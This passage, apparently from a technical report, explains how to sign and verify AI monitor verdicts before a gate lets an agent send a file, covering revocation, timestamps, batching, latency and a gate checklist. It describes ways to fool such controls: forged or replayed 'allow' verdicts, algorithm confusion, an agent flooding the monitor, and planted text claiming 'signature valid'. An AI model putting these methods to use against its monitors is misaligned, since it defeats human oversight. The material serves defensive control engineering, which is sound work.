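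Pinning becomes laborious when there are many signers or keys change often. The usual alternative is a certificate, signed by a certificate authority and valid only between two dates. The verifier then has to pin only the authority's key. Figuera uses a simplified version for Sello, where a trusted operator signs one file that lists every service's key. Owners may keep a copy for up to 24 hours, so an owner who stores cancellations for the same period may keep accepting a cancelled key for a day. He describes the file as a stopgap and expects to move to short-lived certificates.

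Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, already issues short-lived certificates. The signer generates a new key pair and proves its identity through an existing login system. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The signer uses the private key to sign, records the signature in a public log, and discards the key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker who takes over the login can still obtain new certificates.

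SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs, suits monitors that run without a person logging in. The company's identity service checks facts about a program, such as which machine and container it is running in, and gives it a certificate for a name such as "production leak-monitor". In SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, certificates last an hour by default and renew automatically. The company usually runs the identity service itself, so the certificates help its gate distinguish one program from another but don't give the partner's auditor independent evidence of a program's identity.

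### Keys inside the record

Some formats have put the public key in the record so that a verifier has everything in one place, but this defeats the purpose of signing. Someone who wants to change "block" to "allow" can edit the record, sign it with a new private key and replace the public key with the matching one. A verifier that uses the key in the record will then accept the forgery.

A public stress test of the April 2026 revision of Farley's draft showed that it did not stop verifiers from accepting a key carried in the record itself. The next revision forbids this unless an authenticated outside source confirms the key. Farley calls a signature checked against an attacker's key "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. He also published a set of records with embedded keys, in several layouts, that a correct verifier must reject. Verifier software may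 offer a temporary option to accept such keys while users migrate, but the option must be off by default, display a warning and be removed in a later release. A verifier should also report where it got the key, so the auditor can tell whether it came from a website or from her own files.

A record can safely carry a certificate, because the verifier checks the certificate against an authority's key it already holds. AIREP follows the same principle. Under Abak's rules, when a record's producer supplies its own key, the record may be intact, but the key does not establish who wrote it.

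### A key stolen on day 10

*Rotation* means replacing a key on schedule, and *revocation* means declaring that verifiers should no longer rely on it. Rotation limits how many records one stolen key can cast doubt on. A monitor that signs 10,000 verdicts a day signs 3.65 million with each key if it rotates keys yearly, and about 300,000 if it rotates them monthly.

To rotate a signing key, the company publishes the new public key, waits until every gate has it, switches the signer over, and destroys the old signing key. A separate key, kept offline, should sign the list of public keys. If only the old key authenticated the new one, a thief who had the old key could introduce a key of his own.

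Suppose a thief copies the monitor's key on day 10. The company discovers the theft on day 40, revokes the key and replaces it. An auditor later receives three records, dated day 5, day 20 and day 45, and all three signatures verify against the old key.

If she could rely on the dates, she would accept the record from day 5, because the thief did not yet have the key, and reject the one from day 45, because the monitor had stopped using the key. The record from day 20 could be from the monitor or the thief. But whoever signs a record also writes its date, so on day 30 the thief can sign an "allow" dated day 5, and the signature will be as valid as the monitor's. Farley's validity dates don't prevent this, since the thief can choose any date within them.

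The auditor needs a time from somebody who does not hold the key. Adams (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, also known as RFC 3161, specifies how a time-stamping authority can provide one. The steps, which /n software's *SecureBlackbox 16* sets out for programmers, are:

1. The monitor signs the record.
2. It hashes the signature and sends the digest to the authority.
3. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the digest and the time together, and returns the result.

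The monitor sends a digest of the signature for timestamping because a timestamp on the record alone would show only that the text existed, and someone could have signed it later. The timestamp proves that the signature existed by the stated time, though the signature may be older. Someone who obtained the key on day 10 could not have made a signature stamped on day 5.

The timestamping authority's clock has to be right, and its key has to stay secret. Debian's *tsa-policy.md*, a policy for such authorities, requires them to keep their clocks in step with universal time. A public log can also timestamp records by noting when each entry arrived. Farley describes sending receipts to Rekor, Sigstore's log, to stop operators from backdating them. If the company already lodges a daily Merkle root with an outside party, the root's date shows that the records it covers existed by then, with no extra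 work.

Figuera's rule for Sello uses the log's time. Each revoked key has a `revoked_at` date, and an owner rejects any receipt that the log recorded at or after that date. The table applies the rule to the three records and to the thief's backdated one, assuming that the three reached the log on their stated dates.

| Date in the record | Time in the log | Revoked from day 40 | Revoked from day 10 |
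|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 5 | Accept | Accept |
| Day 20 | Day 20 | Accept | Reject |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | Reject | Reject |
| Day 5 (forged) | Day 30 | Accept | Reject |

If the company sets `revoked_at` to the day it discovered the theft, the forgery passes. Figuera acknowledges that forgeries logged between the theft and that date remain valid under his rule. A verifier can catch this forgery by also requiring the two times to agree within a few minutes, but a thief who signs on day 20 and dates the record day 20 would still succeed. Setting `revoked_at` to day 10 stops every forgery, but it also rejects a month of genuine verdicts and requires the company to know when the theft happened. The signer's separate list would help the company recover the genuine verdicts, provided the thief could not alter the list.

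A dishonest company could also abuse the early date. If its monitor really did allow the leak on day 20, the company could claim that someone stole the key on day 10 and disown the verdict. The auditor should ask for evidence of the theft before accepting the date, and the contract could require the company to report a theft within a fixed time.

The use of log time for revocation, which Figuera presents as new, may be new for agent receipts, but Adams's 2001 document already has an annex on proving that someone made a signature while its certificate was valid. Short-lived certificates depend on the same technique. A Sigstore certificate expires in ten minutes, so a verifier who checks the signature a year later needs the log's time to know that the signer signed before the certificate expired.

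AIREP is stricter. If the verifier's own list shows the key as revoked, the record drops to the lowest assurance level, which establishes only that the record is well formed and matches its own hash, not who wrote it. Abak does not let the producer's timestamp restore the higher level. An outside timestamp could support a separate judgement about the past, but it does not change the AIREP level. All four records in the table would therefore end up at the lowest level, including the genuine one from day 5.

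AIREP's rule is simple and safe for a gate, which has no need to accept an old key, but it discards good evidence in an archive. A verifier that listed routinely retired keys as revoked would downgrade every record signed with them. Joel Hillier's independent AIREP verifier matched the expected results on 17 of 18 test cases. In the remaining case, the expected results listed the signature check as passed, but Hillier's verifier had stopped at the revoked key before running the check. The project's log attributes the mismatch to the expected results, which needed correcting.

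### Splitting the key

*Threshold signing* divides a key among several machines so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. FROST, published as RFC 9591 in 2024, does this for Ed25519 and similar schemes.

In the small example with powers of 2 modulo 23, the secret was 7 and the signer's arithmetic was modulo 11. Someone setting up the system picks a random slope, say 3, and computes 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The results modulo 11 are 10, 2 and 5, and each of three machines gets one of them as its *share*. Any two points determine the line and therefore its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. One point alone is consistent with every possible secret.

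Suppose machines 1 and 3 sign. The value at zero is 7 times the first share plus 5 times the third, modulo 11, so machine 1 computes 7 × 10 = 70, which is 4, and machine 3 computes 5 × 5 = 25, which is 3. These weighted shares add up to the secret, 7, but neither machine reveals its own. The steps are then:

1. Machine 1 picks the nonce 2 and publishes 2² = 4. Machine 3 picks 3 and publishes 2³ = 8.
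2. Multiplying the published values gives 32, which is 9 modulo 23. This is the commitment R.
3. With a challenge of 3, machine 1 responds with 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, which is 3. Machine 3 responds with 3 + 3 × 3 = 12, which is 1.
4. The responses add up to 4.

The signature has R = 9 and S = 4, the same values the single signer produced with a nonce of 5. An ordinary verifier can check it without knowing that two machines were involved. In full FROST, each machine uses two nonces and mixes them in a way that depends on the record and everyone's commitments. Otherwise, a dishonest participant could combine several unfinished signing sessions into a forgery.

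FROST signers can't use deterministic nonces as Ed25519 does, and must choose new random ones for every signature. If a machine derived its nonce from the record, a dishonest partner could ask it to sign the same record twice, change its own contribution the second time, and use the repeated nonce to recover the honest machine's weighted share.

Splitting a key among three servers protects against a thief who breaks into one of them, and signing continues if one server fails. It does little to stop the company from misusing the key if a single administrator can log in to all three. To convince the partner, the company could hold one share and an outside firm another, with both needed to sign. The outside firm must then check requests before signing, because if it approves whatever the company sends, the company can still get any verdict signed. The firm could run its own copy of the monitor,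 or at least refuse records with old dates or reused sequence numbers.

Two ordinary signatures from separate keys give much the same protection as one FROST signature. They take up more space, but unlike a FROST signature, they let the auditor see who signed and let the parties use different schemes. For a company with one monitor and one outside firm, two signatures are probably the better choice.

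### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the victims included the US commerce secretary and that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It also reports that several sources link the group to China.

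The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a *token*, a signed statement that the person is who they claim to be. The mail system accepts this token much as a gate accepts a signed "allow". With the key, the group could sign its own tokens for any account where the mail system would accept them.

Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It rotated the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and stopped rotating them in 2021 after a manual change contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts but had not yet extended it to consumer ones. It also had no alert to tell staff that a key was too old. Verifiers therefore still accepted the key in 2023.

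Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that a consumer key could open government mailboxes because a check was missing. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business keys at one shared address. Its software library checked that a token's signature matched one of the keys, but not whether that key was valid for that kind of account. When developers moved the mail system to the shared address in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks and did not add the second themselves. The mail system then accepted business tokens signed with a consumer key.

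The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule they had written raised several alerts, and they told Microsoft. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June. The attackers turned to phishing almost at once, which suggests that the key had stopped working.

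Nobody has established when or how the theft happened. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said that a memory dump from a crash in April 2021 had probably contained the key, and that the attackers had reached the dump through an engineer's account. In March 2024 it said that it had never found a dump containing the key, though it still thought that operational errors had let the key out of the secure signing system. Microsoft no longer had its logs from the period.

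Microsoft could cancel the tokens and issue new ones. A company whose monitor key was stolen in the same way could not replace its old verdicts, and without a theft date it could not set `revoked_at` reliably. It could defend only verdicts that had an outside timestamp from before the earliest plausible theft. If the key dated from 2016 and could have been stolen as early as April 2021, more than two years of verdicts would be in doubt by the time anyone noticed.

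The company with the file-sending agent could easily omit the same check. Its key list may well contain both the test monitor's key and the live one, and a standard library will report a good signature for either. The gate's own code has to look up the key's entry and confirm that `service`, `environment` and `record_type` match the verdict before acting on it.

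## Measuring and reducing the cost of real-time signing

The gate cannot send the file until it has a verdict it can check, so signing adds to the time the agent spends waiting for the monitor. With Ed25519, the extra computation takes about a tenth of a millisecond, far less than most AI monitors need to reach a verdict. Writing records to disk or calling a key service over a network usually takes longer than the signature.

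### The steps between verdict and gate

After the monitor returns its score, the software does up to five things:

1. **Canonicalising.** The example record comes to about 550 bytes with full-length digests, so putting it into canonical form takes microseconds in a fast programming language.
2. **Hashing.** Hashing the record takes about a microsecond, but the outgoing file can be much larger. SHA-256 runs at roughly 1 to 2 gigabytes a second on a processor with built-in instructions for it, so a 100-megabyte file takes 50 to 100 milliseconds.
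3. **Signing.** The time depends on the scheme and the library.
4. **Calling a key service.** If the key is on another machine, the signer also waits for a network round trip.
5. **Verifying.** The gate rebuilds the canonical form, unless the format signs the bytes as sent, and then checks the signature.

The signer can hash a large file while the monitor is reading it. The gate must also hash the file it is about to send, and it can do so during the same wait if it keeps a copy the agent can't change.

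### Times for each scheme

eBATS's *Measurements of public-key signature systems on one machine* (2026) gives cycle counts for a 2022 Intel laptop processor running at 1.6 GHz. Dividing the median counts by 1,600 gives these times for a 59-byte message:

| Scheme | Sign (microseconds) | Verify (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 26 | 82 |
| ECDSA, P-256 | 74 | 170 |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 1,747 | 28 |
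| RSA, 3,072 bits | 4,733 | 46 |
| Dilithium3 (the submission behind ML-DSA-65) | 150 | 74 |

A similar core running at 3.2 GHz would take about half as long. RSA is the slowest to sign and the fastest to verify, so it would suit a record that many people check but is a poor choice for a monitor that signs constantly.

Speed also depends on the library. The benchmark page for lib25519 (2026) lists results for a 2023 Intel processor, on which the widely used OpenSSL needs 103,247 cycles to make an Ed25519 signature and 341,443 to verify one. The lib25519 library, which was written for this family of curves, needs 27,407 and 96,199. At 3 GHz, OpenSSL would take 34 microseconds to sign and 114 to verify, which is still fast enough for a gate.

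Reloading the key for every verdict can double a program's signing time. On an Intel processor from 2020, OpenSSL takes 116,227 cycles to decode the stored key and 117,272 to sign with it. A separate signing process that keeps the key loaded avoids the repeated decoding.

Measurements of ML-DSA-65 vary more. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi (2026), in *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains*, measured 251 microseconds to sign and 66 to verify on an Intel i9-13900H, using a build without the fastest available code. *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026) gives 458 to sign and 145 to verify. A company should probably allow half a millisecond for an average signature on an ordinary computer. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi also found that adding an elliptic-curve signature to ML-DSA-65 took only 24 microseconds more to sign and 34 more to verify.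 SLH-DSA-128s needed 279 milliseconds to sign, which is too slow for signing individual verdicts at a gate.

Signing times also have a long tail, because an ML-DSA signer discards some attempts and starts again. If each attempt succeeds one time in five, a signature takes five attempts on average, but about 1 percent of signatures (0.8²⁰) need more than 20 and should take at least four times as long as the average. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) reports a similar tail on a 125 MHz microcontroller. Over 100 runs, signing with ML-DSA-65 averaged 257 milliseconds, with a 99th percentile of 953, while verifying took a steady 72 milliseconds. A monitor in a small device with a hard time limit has to allow for the slow signatures.

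### Against the monitor's own delay

Liu and Yu (2026) timed a whole signing program in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. When one AI agent passes work to another, the program signs a digest of each output along with a record of who delegated the task. They ran a three-step chain 1,000 times on an Apple M1 Pro laptop, with fixed text in place of a model's answers. Signing took an average of 0.171 milliseconds per step, and verifying the three-record chain took 0.832 milliseconds. This is several times as long as the signatures alone take, probably because much of the time is spent building and parsing the records in Python.

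Figuera timed Sello's receipts on an Apple M2. Encrypting and signing a receipt took a median of 0.454 milliseconds, and one receipt in a hundred took more than 1.5 milliseconds. The owner needed 0.281 milliseconds to check and decrypt one. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after it answers the agent.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed two monitors in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

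| Operation | Average or median time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| One Ed25519 signature, eBATS | 0.026 |
| One signed record, Liu and Yu | 0.171 |
| One encrypted and signed receipt, Figuera | 0.454 |
| One record signed by two remote machines, Liu and Yu | 3.651 |
| One Llama Guard 3 verdict, Jin and colleagues | 421.2 |
| One Loki fact check, Jin and colleagues | 15,964 |

Llama Guard 3 took nearly 4,000 times as long as signing and verifying one Ed25519 signature. The comparison is rough because the two were timed on different machines and Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard 3 over the internet, but a more careful test would not eliminate a difference that large.

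A test with a real model supports the same conclusion. Liu and Yu had one agent call another, which used a tool and then a language model on the same laptop. The task averaged 813.1 milliseconds with signed evidence and 770.8 without it, and the model accounted for 681.3. They ran only 30 tasks in each condition, and a simpler evidence format was slower, at 826.2, so some of the 42-millisecond difference is noise. Issuing the evidence took 11.6 milliseconds and verifying it took 16.7, much longer than in the local benchmark. This work included getting a second signature from another process and checking nonces against a file.

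The 3.651 milliseconds in the table was measured on small cloud machines in three separate data-centre zones. It excludes the time taken to encrypt connections or call a cloud key service, so a company that signs through such a service should expect a longer delay and measure it from the machine that will make the calls. The company can avoid most of those calls by having the key service certify a short-lived key, which the local signing process uses for an hour or so. Anyone who breaks into that process can copy the key, but it soon expires.

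Signing can take longer than judging if the monitor is very simple. A short list of rules might run in 20 microseconds, and signing with Ed25519 would take several times as long. If the agent makes only a few proposals a second, the total time is still too small to notice.

### Power-grid protection messages

When a protective relay in an electrical substation detects a fault, it sends a message telling circuit breakers to open. IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices, allows about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent of these messages to arrive. Because a forged message could cut off power, the 2007 first edition of the companion security standard, IEC 62351-6, specified RSA signatures for them, but the time limit was too short for signatures to be used.

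Relay processors were too slow to sign messages within the time limit. A 2,048-bit RSA signature would take more than half the limit on eBATS's 2022 laptop processor, and relays of that period had much weaker processors. The 2020 edition instead specifies message authentication codes (MACs), computed with a key that a server distributes to a group of devices. A modern computer takes about a microsecond to compute a MAC on a short message.

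Any device in the group can therefore forge a message from any other. A utility can accept this risk because it owns all the devices and mainly fears outsiders.

Ed25519 would probably fit the 3-millisecond limit today. On the ARM Cortex-A53, a small processor common in embedded devices, lib25519 needs about 86,000 cycles to sign and 313,000 to verify, or 0.09 and 0.31 milliseconds at 1 GHz. But substations also send streams of current and voltage measurements, typically 4,000 messages a second from each source where the grid runs at 50 Hz. That is one message every 0.25 milliseconds, which is too fast for one such core to verify even a single stream.

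If a gate has similarly tight limits, the company can attach a MAC to each verdict so the gate can act on it, and sign the same record for the archive a moment later. The auditor relies only on the signature.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A single signature can cover many verdicts. The signer arranges them in a Merkle tree, the structure that Farley's commitment mode uses for the fields of one record. For eight verdict records R₁ to R₈, the signer computes:

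Lᵢ = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ Rᵢ) for each record

N₁₂ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂), and in the same way N₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈

N₁₄ = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄), and in the same way N₅₈

root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)

Then it signs the root. If the file-sending agent's "allow" is R₃, the company can prove that the signature covers it by giving the auditor R₃, its position in the tree, and the three digests L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₈. These digests are the *inclusion proof*. The auditor checks it in five steps:

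1. She hashes R₃ to get L₃.
2. She combines L₃ with L₄ to get N₃₄.
3. She combines N₁₂ with N₃₄ to get N₁₄.
4. She combines N₁₄ with N₅₈ to get the root.
5. She checks the signature on the root.

The company cannot use the same root to prove a different version of R₃. For the auditor's calculation to start from a different record and still end at the signed root, two different inputs would have to give the same SHA-256 digest, and finding such inputs is infeasible.

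Doubling the number of records adds one digest to each proof, so a proof in a tree of *n* records contains about log₂ *n* digests of 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a log of AI agents' actions built this way. Its proofs took 320 bytes with 1,000 entries and 448 bytes with 10,000.

Creating a proof took 19 milliseconds for a log of 10,000 entries, because the program loaded every digest in the tree to find the 14 it needed. The time grew in proportion to the size of the log, and a planned test at 100,000 entries was impractical. A company should store the tree so that its software can fetch only the digests each proof needs.

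An inclusion proof also gives the auditor a digest of somebody else's verdict, here R₄. The random `nonce` in each record stops her from checking guesses about that verdict against the digest, as long as she doesn't know the nonce.

### Signing a thousand verdicts a second

A large service might produce 1,000 verdicts a second, or 86.4 million a day. At 550 bytes each, the records would take about 48 gigabytes a day. Signing each record with Ed25519 adds 64 bytes per record, or 5.5 gigabytes a day. Signing with ML-DSA-65 instead adds 3,309 bytes per record, or 286 gigabytes a day, which is six times the size of the records.

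Mikhaiel and Ghadafi found a similar problem with blockchains, which also keep every signature. They estimated that Bitcoin's ledger, about 0.76 terabytes in August 2026, would have reached 5.3 terabytes if every past transaction had used ML-DSA-65. They concluded that storage may be a bigger obstacle than verification time.

Some signature schemes, such as BLS, let anyone merge many signatures into one short one. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), ML-DSA has no comparable built-in feature. The company therefore has to combine the records before signing, which is what a Merkle tree does. With *n* verdicts in a batch and a signature of *s* bytes, each verdict needs

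32 × log₂ *n* + *s* / *n* bytes

for its inclusion proof and its share of the signature. For ML-DSA-65 at 1,000 verdicts a second, this gives:

| Verdicts per batch | Time to fill | Bytes per verdict | Gigabytes a day | Signatures a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3,309 | 286 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 8 milliseconds | 510 | 44 | 125 |
| 64 | 64 milliseconds | 244 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 1 second | 323 | 28 | 1 |

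Batches of 1,024 need more storage per verdict than batches of 64, because beyond about 70 verdicts per batch the longer proofs add more data than sharing a signature saves. Large batches are still useful when signing is slow or the key service limits the number of signatures. At this rate, signing every verdict separately with SLH-DSA would keep about 279 processor cores busy, while signing once per batch of 1,024 would use less than a third of one core.

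Batching does not save space with Ed25519, because two digests already take up as much room as a signature.

An archive that keeps each batch together can store much less, because it can recompute the proofs from the records on request. Besides the records, it only needs the signed roots, which come to about 280 megabytes a day for batches of 1,024.

Checking the archive also becomes faster. At the eBATS speeds, one core would need about two hours to verify a day's worth of Ed25519 signatures. Verifying the 84,375 signatures on the roots instead would take about six seconds, plus perhaps a few minutes to rehash the records.

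Batching delays verdicts. The first verdict in a batch of 1,024 waits about a second for the batch to fill, and the average verdict waits half that. At ten verdicts a second, the batch would take 102 seconds to fill, so the signer should also close each batch after a fixed time. A one-second wait is fine for an archive but would more than triple the delay of a monitor that takes 421 milliseconds. A batch of eight would add only a few milliseconds and could work for a gate, but it saves less storage.

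A crash can also leave the verdicts in an unfinished batch without any signature. These drawbacks are another reason to keep an Ed25519 signature on each verdict and use the post-quantum scheme only for the batches. The two kinds of signature together take up less than 6 gigabytes a day if the archive keeps its batches whole.

### Before or after the file leaves

The company can sign a verdict before or after the gate acts on it. Signing afterwards removes the delay, but if the signer crashes after the gate has released a file, no signed verdict shows why the file was released. Someone with access to the queue could also change "block" to "allow" before the verdict is signed.

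An "allow" for an irreversible action, such as sending a file outside the company, should therefore be signed before the action proceeds, which adds a fraction of a millisecond. Signing a "block" is less urgent, because a gate that stops everything by default will hold the file whether or not the signed "block" has arrived.

Storing the record safely may take longer than signing it. In Zhang's log, recording an action that changed something took about 1.3 milliseconds, most of it spent writing to storage, and the program handled about 400 actions a second on a fast desktop computer. Zhang suggests writing several records in one disk operation. If the company releases the file before the record is on disk, it could lose the signed verdict in a power failure.

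### Output judged in pieces

A chatbot usually shows its reply while the model is still writing it, and a monitor may judge the text in pieces. Suppose a monitor judges a reply of about 2,400 characters in 12 pieces. Signing and verifying all 12 verdicts with Ed25519 takes about 1.3 milliseconds of computing. Twelve ML-DSA-65 signatures would take up 40 kilobytes, more than 16 times the size of the reply.

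Each signed verdict has to identify the piece it covers, or someone could reorder the pieces or move one to another conversation. Liu and Yu's format includes a signed label for what each record covers, such as a set number of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model writes). But their program does not implement session identifiers or piece numbers, and they warn against claiming protection from reordering without them.

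The record for each piece could contain the session, the piece's number, and a running digest. If *pᵢ* is the *i*th piece, the running digest is

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *pᵢ*),

starting from 32 zero bytes. Each digest depends on all the text so far, so the verdict on piece 7 also fixes what the first six pieces were. The last record needs a mark saying that it is the last. Otherwise somebody could drop a final "block" and present the earlier "allow" verdicts as a complete set.

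To use fewer signatures, the monitor can put a MAC on each piece's verdict for the gate and sign once at the end, over a record that lists all the verdicts and the final running digest. If the conversation breaks off, the monitor should sign the record so far, because the user has already seen part of the reply. Blocking piece 7 likewise can't retract the first six pieces, which the user has already seen. A company that needs to prevent this has to hold back the text until the monitor has judged all of it.

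### When verdicts arrive too fast

If a system receives verdicts faster than it can sign or store them, the queue grows until the arrival rate falls. A program that can handle 400 verdicts a second but receives 1,000 falls behind by 600 every second. After a minute, 36,000 verdicts are waiting, and a new one will wait 90 seconds.

Signing may not limit throughput. At the speed Mikhaiel and Ghadafi report, one core makes an ML-DSA-65 signature in 251 microseconds, or nearly 4,000 a second. But at the eBATS speed for 3,072-bit RSA, a core makes only about 210 signatures a second.

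Batch size can adapt to the load. While the signer works on one root, new verdicts collect, and the next batch takes all of them. When traffic is light, most batches contain a single verdict, and no verdict waits for a batch to fill. At 1,000 verdicts a second, each batch would hold about five verdicts with 3,072-bit RSA and about 280 with SLH-DSA. With SLH-DSA, the average verdict would wait about 420 milliseconds for the current signature to finish and then for its own.

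The company should not let the system skip signatures when it is busy. A hijacked agent could flood the monitor with harmless proposals and then send the file while signatures were being skipped. A limit on how many proposals each agent may make per second prevents this and stops one agent from delaying the others. When an agent exceeds its limit, the monitoring service can sign one record a second with the number of proposals it refused, which takes almost no computation however large the flood.

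## Checking a verdict before acting on it

A signed "allow" protects the company only if the gate checks it before sending the file. The gate needs to check more than the signature, because a record with a valid signature may be a week old, approve a different recipient, or come from a test monitor.

### The gate's procedure

When the agent proposes to send a file, the gate makes its own copy of the file and the proposed action, chooses a random nonce, and sends all three to the monitoring service. It also notes the time. The monitor puts the nonce in its verdict record. When the signed record comes back, the gate works through eight steps:

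```
on receiving message for request:

  1. record, signature = strict_parse(message)
  2. entry = own_key_list[record.issuer_id]
  3. verify(entry.algorithm, entry.public_key, record, signature)
  4. entry is in date, not revoked, and listed for this
     service, environment and record type
  5. record.nonce == request.nonce
     request is less than 5 seconds old and still open; close it
  6. record.action_digest == digest(request.action)
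     record.item_digest   == digest(request.file)
     record.agent_id      == request.agent_id
  7. record.policy_digest   == digest of the current policy
     record.monitor_version == approved version
     record.threshold       == current threshold
  8. record.verdict == "allow"

  every step passed:  send request.file as request.action specifies
  anything else:      send nothing and log the step that failed
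```

The gate checks the signature before the nonce so that someone without the signing key cannot use up an open request by sending invalid records. If the signature covers the bytes as sent, the gate can verify it before parsing the record.

| Step | What can happen if the gate skips it |
|---|---|
| 1. Parse strictly | The signature library and the gate read different verdicts from one record |
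| 2. Use its own key and algorithm | A forger chooses a key or algorithm that makes a false record pass |
| 3. Verify the signature | Anyone on the network changes "block" to "allow" |
| 4. Check the key's dates and use | A cancelled key, or the test monitor's key, opens the live gate |
| 5. Check nonce and age | Someone uses Monday's "allow" to send the file again on Friday |
| 6. Compare the digests | The agent gets approval for the partner's address and sends the file elsewhere |
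| 7. Check the policy | An "allow" under last month's rules works after the company has tightened them |
| 8. Read the verdict | The gate sends a file that the monitor blocked, because the signed "block" is genuine |

Strict parsing includes rejecting a record with a missing field. Suppose an old version of the monitor signs records without a nonce, and a bug has also lost the gate's copy of the nonce. The comparison in step 5 would then pass in many programming languages, because they treat two missing values as equal.

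In step 8, the gate should permit the action only if the decision is "allow". An access decision in Farley's format can be "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". A gate that stops only on "deny" would send the file when the decision is "require_approval", before anyone had approved it.

### Algorithm confusion

JSON Web Tokens are signed statements that many websites use to record who has logged in. Each token begins with a header whose `alg` field names the algorithm. Many early libraries used whatever algorithm the token named. In 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean reported two ways to exploit this.

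One attack used the value `none`, which the standard provides for tokens that some other mechanism already protects. Several libraries treated a token with the label `none` and an empty signature as verified, so an attacker could forge any token.

The other turned a public key into a shared secret. Suppose the company's gate expects RSA signatures and calls a library function with the record and the monitor's public key:

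1. The attacker changes "block" to "allow" and changes the algorithm label from RSA to HS256, which is a MAC.
2. The attacker computes a MAC on the altered record, using the text of the monitor's public key as the secret. The company publishes that key on its website.
3. The library reads the label, treats the key it was given as a MAC secret, computes the same tag and accepts the record.

The gate's mistake was to use whichever verification method the message named, so the attacker did not need to break RSA. RFC 8725, the IETF's 2020 guidance on JSON Web Tokens, requires libraries to let the calling program specify which algorithms it accepts, and requires each key to be used with only one algorithm.

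Farley's verifiers take the algorithm from the receipt's own label, but he currently lists three signature algorithms and no MAC, so a verifier that supports only those three is safe from this attack. A general-purpose token library may support many more algorithms. A gate that takes the algorithm from its own key list, as AIREP requires, can still handle chains that mix algorithms.

### Old verdicts

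A replayed "allow" for the same file and the same address passes the digest comparison, so only the nonce and the time limit can stop it. Suppose the monitor allows a file at nine in the morning. At noon the partner warns that an intruder is reading its mailbox, and the address goes on a live list that the monitor checks. The monitor would now block the file, but anyone who can replay the nine o'clock verdict can have the file sent again unless the nonce or the time limit stops them.

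Farley recommends that verifiers reject a receipt more than 24 hours old when someone presents it as current permission. This rule would still let through an "allow" issued earlier the same day.

The gate measures the procedure's five-second limit on its own clock, starting when it sends the request, so an error in the monitor's clock cannot extend the limit. Five seconds suits a monitor that answers in half a second, but one that searches the web to check facts would need a longer limit.

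A nonce prevents replay only if the gate remembers which nonces it has already accepted. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. The operator signs a *mission* that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time, and the gate rejects any action outside it. The paper proves that nobody can run a completed mission again, but the proof assumes that nobody can roll back the gate's registry of completed missions. If an administrator restores the registry from an earlier backup, a completed mission can become active again, and its signature will still verify.

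The file gate can avoid the problem by keeping its open requests only in memory. After a crash the list is empty, so every earlier verdict fails and the agent has to ask again.

Unlike a verifier deciding whether to act on a verdict, an auditor should not apply a time limit, since it would reject every record in an old archive. Farley tells verifiers examining past decisions to report a receipt's age and leave the judgement to the reader.

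### A recipient changed after approval

The digest comparison in step 6 catches a changed address only if the gate then carries out exactly the action it hashed. If the gate hashes a file and later reopens it by name, the agent can replace the contents in between. The gate therefore hashes and acts on its own copy.

The people an address reaches can also change while its text stays the same. If the approved recipient is a mailing list and someone adds an outsider to it after the monitor has judged the proposal, the digest still matches. The gate should replace the list with its members' addresses before it requests a verdict.

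Agents can phrase the same action in several ways, so a program has to translate each proposal into a standard form before anyone can hash or judge it. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that their guarantees fail if this translation is wrong, because two different actions could get the same standard form. Their program must reject an unclear value or request clarification, and may not substitute the nearest known object.

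The policy can also change between approval and action. Farley requires any verifier that checks the policy to compare the receipt's digest with the policy now in force, because a receipt can refer to a genuine policy that the company has since replaced. This is rare for a monitor's verdicts, which expire quickly, but a person's approval may last for days. An auditor should instead compare the digest with the policy in force on the date of the record.

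### Why a language model cannot do the check

Showing a language model agent a record marked "signature valid" and telling it to send only approved files does not verify the signature. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, for instance in a document it summarises, can write the same words.

Verifying a signature means computing a hash and doing exact arithmetic on numbers of about 77 digits. A model can call a program that does this, but the program should pass its result directly to the gate, because a model in between can misreport the result or be persuaded to ignore it.

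Errico argues more generally that the model and the software around it cannot serve as a security boundary, because the same input can produce different behaviour, nobody can reliably inspect the model's reasoning, and the model reads text that attackers may have written. But a proposed action is a structured request that an ordinary program can examine before the action is carried out.

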